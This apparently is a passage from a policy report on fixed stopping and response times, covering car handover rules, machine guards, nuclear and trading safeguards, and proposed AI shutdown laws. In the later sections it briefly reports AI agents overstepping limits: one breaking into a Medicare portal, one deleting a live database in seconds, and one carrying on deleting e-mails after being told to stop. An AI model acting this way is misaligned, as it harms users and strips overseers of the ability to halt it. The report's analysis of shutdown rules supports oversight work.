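For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the regulation sets a stricter test. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed. At a difference of 40 km/h this comes to about 1.3 seconds. The test applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and its speed stays constant.

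The guarantee is weaker for pedestrians, who should not be on these roads but sometimes enter them. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. Above 60 km/h, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

### How long drivers take

The ten-second rule applies to handovers that can wait, and whether ten seconds is enough depends on the driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected mean take-over times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. According to SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute where one of the researchers worked, they used three methods, including comparing pairs of conditions within the same study and looking for correlations between studies.

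By all three methods, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else they had to look at. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were faster the next time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found no consistent effect of age.

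Some of this evidence supports the regulation, which requires a sound or vibration with every demand. But the car can suspend only its own screens, so a film on the driver's phone will keep playing. The effect of practice also suggests that drivers respond faster in experiments with repeated takeovers than they would on the road, where months could pass between demands.

Most experiments had tested urgent takeovers, although drivers will more often take over for routine reasons, such as leaving the motorway. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, studied routine takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without another task, and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka Magazine's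 *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*.

At 70 mph a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157 it could have begun its minimum risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds and stopped after about 18, nearly 8 seconds before the slowest driver took control. That driver may have been able to respond much sooner but seen no reason to. Zhang and colleagues likewise call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. The experiment had 26 drivers, too few to show how common such slow takeovers are.

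### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose 100 drivers each take 5 seconds to respond. In another group of 100, 95 take 4 seconds and 5 take 24. Both groups average 5 seconds, half of what the regulation allows, but five drivers in the second group respond far too late.

This is a problem for the meta-analysis because its data are means. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote it, caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) likewise reports advice from the simulator study that designers should look at the range of times and not just the average.

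The meta-analysis found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so a distraction that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more. For example, if the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1 second, a 10-second limit is seven standard deviations above the mean. If both figures double, the limit is only two standard deviations above the mean.

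In simulator studies, drivers also tend to take longer to resume control when the first alert gives them more time, so the time they need depends partly on the time available. Raising the limit from 10 seconds to 15 would probably give some slow drivers enough time, but it would also let others take longer than they do now. A slow response in an unhurried experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same driver would miss a 10-second limit with an alarm sounding.

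### Hands on the wheel

Take-over time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from the time drivers take to look at the road and the time they take to put their hands on the wheel. A driver can do all of these things without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath for German insurers, used a more demanding end point, full physical and cognitive control. The time needed then includes checking the mirrors, judging the speed of the surrounding traffic and steadying the car. The 129-study analysis measured how soon drivers took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers who get less warning tend to respond sooner but drive worse.

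Under Regulation 157, the handover ends early in this process, once the driver takes hold of the steering wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because their gaze is mainly on the road or the mirrors. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take over by steering or braking hard enough to override the system. The regulation does not require any check that the driver understands what is happening around the car.

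The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects to a similar shortcut in newer rules for driver assistance. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky “Level 2++” technology in Europe*, it argues that people can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that eye-tracking cannot detect this. The objection seems stronger for Level 3, where the driver may have been watching a film until the alarm sounded, than for Level 2, where the driver is supposed to have been watching the road all along.

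### A driver who falls asleep

Regulation 157 allows drivers to stop watching the road but not to sleep. The car has to monitor them through signs such as blinking, eye closure, head movements and use of the controls. It may treat a driver as available only if at least two such signs have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

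A driver who dozes off just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand and 55 seconds before the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is a worst case, since the first warning comes after 30 seconds and would wake many people.

If the car reaches roadworks 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, it may still class the driver as available when it demands a handover. The driver has to wake up before starting the tasks an alert driver would begin at once, and may be groggy for longer than 10 seconds. The rule then depends on the car being able to stop on its own, because there is no reliable upper limit on how long a sleeping driver needs to take over.

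### Does the fallback make up for slow drivers?

A fixed number is easy to test. An inspector can ignore the car's demand to take over and check that the warning grows stronger within 4 seconds and that the car waits at least 10 seconds and then stops. If the car fails, the manufacturer cannot get approval. Boeing's four-second assumption was not a binding requirement of this kind.

Ten seconds is far too long to wait in some emergencies, a problem the regulation largely solves by making the car handle them. Ten seconds is also too short for some drivers, but the regulation addresses much of this problem too. A driver who needs 25 seconds does not cause a crash by being late, because the car has stopped by then. The 10 seconds is mainly a limit on how long the car waits for the driver, rather than an estimate of how fast people are.

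Stopping also has risks, because a car that cannot reach the hard shoulder may stop in a motorway lane, where other drivers have to notice and avoid it. This can happen when a driver falls ill, which is rare, but also when a driver is slow or distracted. A longer wait would lead to fewer of these stops, but a car with a problem would keep driving for longer.

The fallback also depends on equipment that may itself be faulty, and the regulation accepts that a car may not fully comply after a severe failure. The 10 seconds start when the car issues the demand, not when the fault occurs. If a lane keeping system misread the road as Uber's software did in Tempe, it would issue no demand, and the driver would have no reason to look up.

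The rule's largest gap is that it gives little protection when a driver responds quickly but badly. The minimum risk manoeuvre protects people when the driver does nothing. If the driver grabs the wheel after 3 seconds, glances ahead and switches the system off, the car has met its obligation and the manoeuvre no longer applies. Under the regulation, switching off the lane keeping system must not switch off automatic emergency braking, but this braking helps only once a collision is close and may not prevent a bad lane change. A gradual handover, in which the car kept steering until the driver had shown steady control, would address this problem better than a longer countdown.

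### New rules in 2026

Recent changes to Regulation 157 concern matters other than the handover rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes an amendment, passed by 37 votes to none, on lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts. Another amendment, due for a vote in March 2027, covers cars that can use the system in several territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A newer regulation may exempt some systems from the 10-second rule. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They also cover Level 3. One version, Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Under a proposed amendment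 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a lane keeping system approved under Regulation 185 would no longer have to meet Regulation 157, including its 10-second rule.

The other version is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on a draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). But as of May the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so it had no federal handover time.

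Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a February draft of China's own standard, which required a Level 3 car to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" if its driver did not respond. This strategy could include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping. The final version of the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

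The new UN rules keep an automatic fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the car must check that the driver is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe condition if the driver does not respond. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs gives examples of where the car might stop, from its own lane to the nearest parking space.

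The method of approval is different, though. Manufacturers have to use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a meeting report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the rules rely more on safety cases and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would presumably have to justify the time it gives drivers in its safety case.

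Such a justification needs good data on slow drivers. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal calls for manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios but no longer mentions the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. If 1 driver in 100 is too slow, a test of 26 drivers has a 77% chance of including no slow drivers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would be late, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 drivers and find that all of them respond on time.

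## Rules that fix a stopping time, and what AI law asks for

Safety rules set specific times for a stop or a response, and the ten-second handover is one of them. The method for setting these times differs among factory standards, chemical plants, carmakers, nuclear regulators and financial regulators. Laws and bills on AI increasingly call for developers to be able to shut a system down, but the main ones do not specify how quickly.

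### Machinery: stopping time and distance

A light curtain stops a machine when a person breaks its beams. If the curtain is too close to the machine, a hand can reach the moving parts before they stop. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing such guards, therefore ties the distance to the stopping time. Its 2010 edition used the formula

S = K × T + C

S is the distance from the guard to the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine stops. C allows for how far someone can reach past the guard before it detects them.

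ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced that edition. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the new formula has two allowances in place of C, one for reach and one for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives K as 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a moving hand or arm.

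If a machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking towards it covers 800 mm in that time. If allowances add another 200 mm, the guard has to be 1,000 mm from the machine.

The formula sets no maximum stopping time, so the designer can choose between better brakes and more floor space. If the factory has room to place the guard only 600 mm away, the 200 mm of allowances leave 400 mm, and the machine has to stop within 0.25 seconds.

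T includes time for detection and actuation but not for diagnosis. The machine stops whenever something breaks the beam, whether a hand or a dropped glove. This works because an unnecessary stop usually costs a factory little.

As a further precaution, the standard requires an engineer who measures T to use the slowest of ten stops. If the machine's behaviour doesn't change, the chance that the next stop is slower than all ten is 1 in 11, or about 9%. It would probably be only slightly slower, since machines vary much less than people do.

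The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards people. Suppose a mobile robot travelling at 1 metre a second reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds. It moves 300 mm in that half second, so the required distance rises from 800 to 1,100 mm, plus allowances.

### Chemical plants and cars: how fast the hazard develops

Engineers in the process industries start with the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the dangerous event it would cause if no protection acted. If the cooling fails on a vessel at 80 °C, its contents warm by 2 °C a minute, and the vessel ruptures at 120 °C, the process safety time is 20 minutes. An automatic shutdown that triggers at 110 °C has 5 minutes to move the valves and stop the heating. In many chemical reactions the heating speeds up as the temperature rises, so the real time would be shorter.

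The car industry's equivalent is the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event. For example, if a fault makes a stationary electric car accelerate at 3 m/s² towards a pedestrian 2 metres away, the car hits the pedestrian after 1.2 seconds. Brakes that can slow it at 9 m/s² have to start within 1.0 second to stop it in time. With a motor twice as strong, they have to start within 0.6 seconds.

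Both intervals start at the fault, so a slow detector uses up part of the time. Each hazard also has its own interval, but to set it, engineers have to identify the hazard beforehand and know how it develops. Boeing identified false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor as a possible failure on the 737 MAX but never analysed them, so a method like this would not have helped.

### Reactors: half an hour without relying on people

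Nuclear regulators, by contrast, use a 30-minute rule, under which a plant's safety should not depend on its operators in the first half hour after a fault. If the fault could become dangerous sooner, equipment has to respond automatically.

Versions of the rule count the time from different moments. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, counts from when the plant shows operators that a safety system is needed. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that the association of western European regulators counts from the event that caused the problem. It also quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

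ONR's rule can determine how large the equipment has to be. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling and a backup system starts automatically, using a tonne of water a minute. An alarm sounds after 2 minutes. Operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and 6 to connect another water supply, so they would probably finish 20 minutes after the failure. Under the rule, safety analysts cannot assume that the operators begin connecting it before minute 32 or finish before minute 38. The tank therefore has to hold at least 38 tonnes instead of 20. If the rule's 30 minutes were counted from the failure instead of the alarm, the minimum would be 36 tonnes.

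ONR's 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide big enough safety systems, because people are most likely to make mistakes soon after a fault, when alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. ONR says it did not derive the 30 minutes from how long operators need, which would depend on the event and the plant. Operators may start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from disabling one that is working correctly and still needed.

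Under the 30-minute rule, designers must assume that people respond slowly and add protection to allow for it. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds, so its designers did not have to add such protection.

ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. A reactor operator may have to choose between several actions, some of which would make things worse.

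### Trading: an alert within five seconds

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm's monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and this is the only step with a numerical time limit. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", and it must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

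A companion regulation for stock exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, explains the five-second limit. It states that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows in order to be effective, and it interprets this as no more than five seconds. The limit is therefore based on what computers can do rather than on how fast losses grow. Knight Capital lost an average of about $850,000 in every five seconds of unintended trading.

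Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 shows that a fast alert may achieve little. Within six seconds of the first orders, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring team's screen, but nearly 14 minutes passed before the trader cancelled the order. The five-second limit would have helped Knight slightly more, but its staff knew something was wrong within about 5 minutes, so an earlier alert could have saved at most about 5 of the 45 minutes.

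The kill function doesn't guarantee a safe state either. It cancels pending orders, but the firm keeps any positions it has already built up by mistake, as Knight did.

RTS 6 does address the decision to stop, by requiring firms to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. It also requires firms to check orders before sending them, as the SEC's market access rule does in the United States.

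### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in power grids. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly and decide to ignore it. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

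The article therefore covers detection, diagnosis and actuation, but sets no time limit for any of them. A provider could comply with a stop button that takes ten minutes to work, if a regulator accepted it as proportionate. Requiring a safe state is still better than requiring only a shutdown, because an agent that stopped halfway through moving a database and left both copies unusable would arguably not meet the safe-state requirement.

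Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

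The regulation moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write those requirements into the machinery rules. Article 14's requirements would then become part of machinery law, which already measures stopping times in fractions of a second.

The delayed standards could still set a stopping time for some kinds of system. But many of the agents in recent incidents would probably fall outside Article 14, because a general coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act.

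### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047 came closer to setting a stopping time. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the training and use of every copy they controlled. They would also have had to describe when they would do this and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

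California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not have one either. The deadlines in both laws are for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours.

Both reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach about 54 days after an agent broke into the portal. Counting from then, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on day 57 and a 15-day deadline on day 69. These dates don't assume that the breach met either law's definition of an incident. If either deadline had applied to notifying victims, Services Australia would have been told sooner than day 83. Neither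 could have stopped the agent, because the break-in took about an hour.

California's SB 53 could indirectly lead to binding stopping times. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking it. If a company promised in its framework to stop a model within ten minutes, it could be fined for taking longer. But the law gives companies little reason to promise a specific time, since a vague promise is easier to keep.

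### Shutdown proposals in 2026

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would require them to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

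Under the bill, the department could order a company to act after a serious incident. The company would have to do three things "as soon as practicable": preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order. This requirement does not apply directly to the stop, for which the bill provides only that the action ordered should be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

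The department could issue an order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that an incident had occurred. One type of incident is unintended behaviour that causes at least $100 million of damage. Knight's losses, at their average rate, would have reached that amount in 10 minutes. Other types, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, require no damage, so the department could act on them earlier. But three officials are unlikely to confer quickly enough to stop something like the 9-second deletion at PocketOS.

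The bill does contain several other times:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks the department to reconsider an order | 48 hours |
| Department decides on that request | 5 days |
| Company asks a court to review the order | 60 days |
| Company stops the system | None stated |

An order stays in force during an appeal, so a company has to stop even if it appeals. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Because the fine is daily, a company that took 1 hour to comply would face the same maximum as one that took 20 hours, and without a stated time limit it's unclear whether either would have broken the law.

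The bill also requires the department to publish voluntary standards within 180 days of the bill becoming law for shutting systems down, and these standards could specify a stopping time.

In November 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, recommended giving California the power to order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. "Immediate" also needs a definition, though it sounds stricter than "promptly". RTS 6 uses the same word for a kill function that cancels electronic orders, which a computer can do in well under a second. Shutting down a model that runs in many data centres could take much longer.

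| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it says about speed of stopping | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing | None in this article |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | "Promptly" | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | In force | Nothing | 15 days or 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Nothing for the stop itself | 15 days |
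| California recommendations | Proposal | "Immediate" | Calls for more reporting |

None of these texts sets a time in seconds or minutes for stopping an AI system. UN Regulation No. 157 does so for automated cars, but it covers one product with a limited set of hazards.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. A time limit means little until someone specifies what the switch would shut off, since cutting off one account and ending every copy of a model are very different jobs.

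### What a fixed time would achieve

The best argument for a numerical time limit is that someone can test it. If a company only has to be able to stop a model "promptly", a regulator must decide what that means, probably after an accident and while the company's lawyers dispute it. With a 5-minute limit, an inspector can order an unannounced drill and time it. Inspectors could borrow the method from ISO 13855 and use the slowest time from ten drills.

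Numbers also let customers compare companies. Someone choosing between two AI agents could learn that one takes 10 seconds to stop and the other 10 minutes, just as drivers can compare the braking distances of cars.

Fixed time limits can also force changes in design, as the 30-minute rule does with water tanks, because they give engineers a specific target that a word like "promptly" does not. In June 2025 Google found the cause of its outage within 10 minutes but needed another 30 to prepare and roll out an off switch it had already built into the code. A 10-minute limit on that second step would have required Google to keep the switch ready to use.

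Testing a stop against a fixed time also shows whether it works at all. When Summer Yue told OpenClaw to stop deleting her e-mails, it carried on. A timed test would have shown beforehand that a chat message was not a reliable way to stop it.

### What a fixed time can miss

A time limit is easiest to test if it starts when someone gives the stop command, but such a limit leaves out everything before that. Knight could probably have met a one-minute limit, because disconnecting a trading system is quick. It would still have lost most of the $460 million while its staff looked for the cause. OpenAI never gave a stop command for the agent in the Medicare portal, so it would not have broken the limit either.

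Starting the clock when a company becomes aware of a problem rewards poor monitoring, because a company that notices a problem later also gets a later deadline.

Hazards also develop at very different speeds. A one-minute limit on stopping a system would be far too long for a deletion that takes 9 seconds and needlessly strict for a chatbot that gives slightly wrong tax advice. An aircraft or factory machine has a fairly stable set of hazards, but the same AI model may summarise documents for one customer and run commands on a live database for another.

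A hasty stop can do harm as well. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the stabilizer motor within 38 seconds, before they had finished trimming the aircraft, and then could not trim it by hand. A stricter deadline would have made this mistake more likely. Stopping an AI system that schedules hospital staff or balances a power grid could be just as damaging if nothing is ready to replace it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that a compulsory kill switch could itself cause a disaster.

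A stop may also affect more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A company with only days or hours to comply can use only the controls it already has.

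Whether to stop before diagnosing depends on how common false alarms are and what a stop costs. Suppose 1 alarm in 20 is real, a real fault costs $10 million a minute, and each unnecessary shutdown costs $5 million.

| Policy | Cost over 20 alarms |
|---|---|
| Shut down at every alarm | $95 million |
| Diagnose for 10 minutes first | $100 million |
| Diagnose for 2 minutes first | $20 million |
| Pause only the risky functions at every alarm, at $200,000 a time | $4 million |

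The table counts only the harm before the stop and the cost of unnecessary stops, and it assumes that diagnosis is always right and that a pause fully contains the fault. Under those assumptions, a company that can only shut everything down should diagnose first if that takes less than about nine and a half minutes. If a low-cost partial stop is available, the company gains nothing by waiting. The AI Kill Switch Act moves towards partial stops by calling for the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or switching to a backup or an earlier version.

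### Rules that would answer these objections

Regulators could set different stopping times for different hazards. Aviation authorities already require more severe failures to be rarer. The EU AI Act similarly varies its deadlines for reporting serious incidents, normally allowing up to 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A stopping time would probably have to depend on what a system can do, not on which model it uses. An agent with permission to delete live data could face a limit of seconds, while the same model without that permission might need no limit.

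The classes would still be rough, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Regulators could handle this the way ONR handles the 30-minute rule. ONR expects new plants to follow the rule but lets an operator argue for a different time with evidence. A default with justified exceptions is more work for inspectors than a single number, but less than calculating a separate time for every use.

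Any such rule should also state when the clock starts and what counts as stopped. The clock could start at the first unauthorised action recorded in the system's logs. Investigators could then check how long the whole sequence took, including detection. Companies would object that they shouldn't be punished for missing a deadline they didn't know had started, and for a well-hidden fault this seems fair. One answer is to set two limits. Inspectors would use drills to test a strict limit on the time from the stop command to a safe state. After real incidents, they would review whether the whole sequence met a separate target.

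The safe state needs to be defined as carefully. For an agent with access to other companies' systems, ending the model's processes may not be enough, because requests the agent has already sent can still take effect, as at PocketOS, and programs it started may keep running. A fuller definition would require the company to revoke the agent's passwords and tokens, cancel pending requests where possible, and keep the logs.

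A rule could instead limit the harm a system can do before it stops, and let the company decide how. If an agent can delete 100 customer records a minute and staff need 10 minutes to stop it, it can delete up to 1,000. If a regulator allowed only 200, the company could either stop the agent within 2 minutes or limit it to 20 records a minute. ISO 13855 gives factories the same kind of choice between a quicker stop and a more distant guard.

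A harm limit doesn't depend on a correct guess about how fast people react. An automatic cap can enforce it, as the $4 billion limit on orders did at Citigroup's New York desk. A harm limit also suits cases where a sudden stop would be dangerous, because slowing the system down may be enough.

But it works only for harm that a computer can count as it happens. Money and deleted records are easy to count, but the damage from a leaked medical file is not, and even one leaked file may be too many. A cap on the number of actions would not have helped PocketOS either, since the agent deleted the whole database with a single request. For actions like these, the useful time is the delay before they take effect. Railway's 48 hours is one such delay, and a regulator could test it by deleting a volume and trying to recover it.
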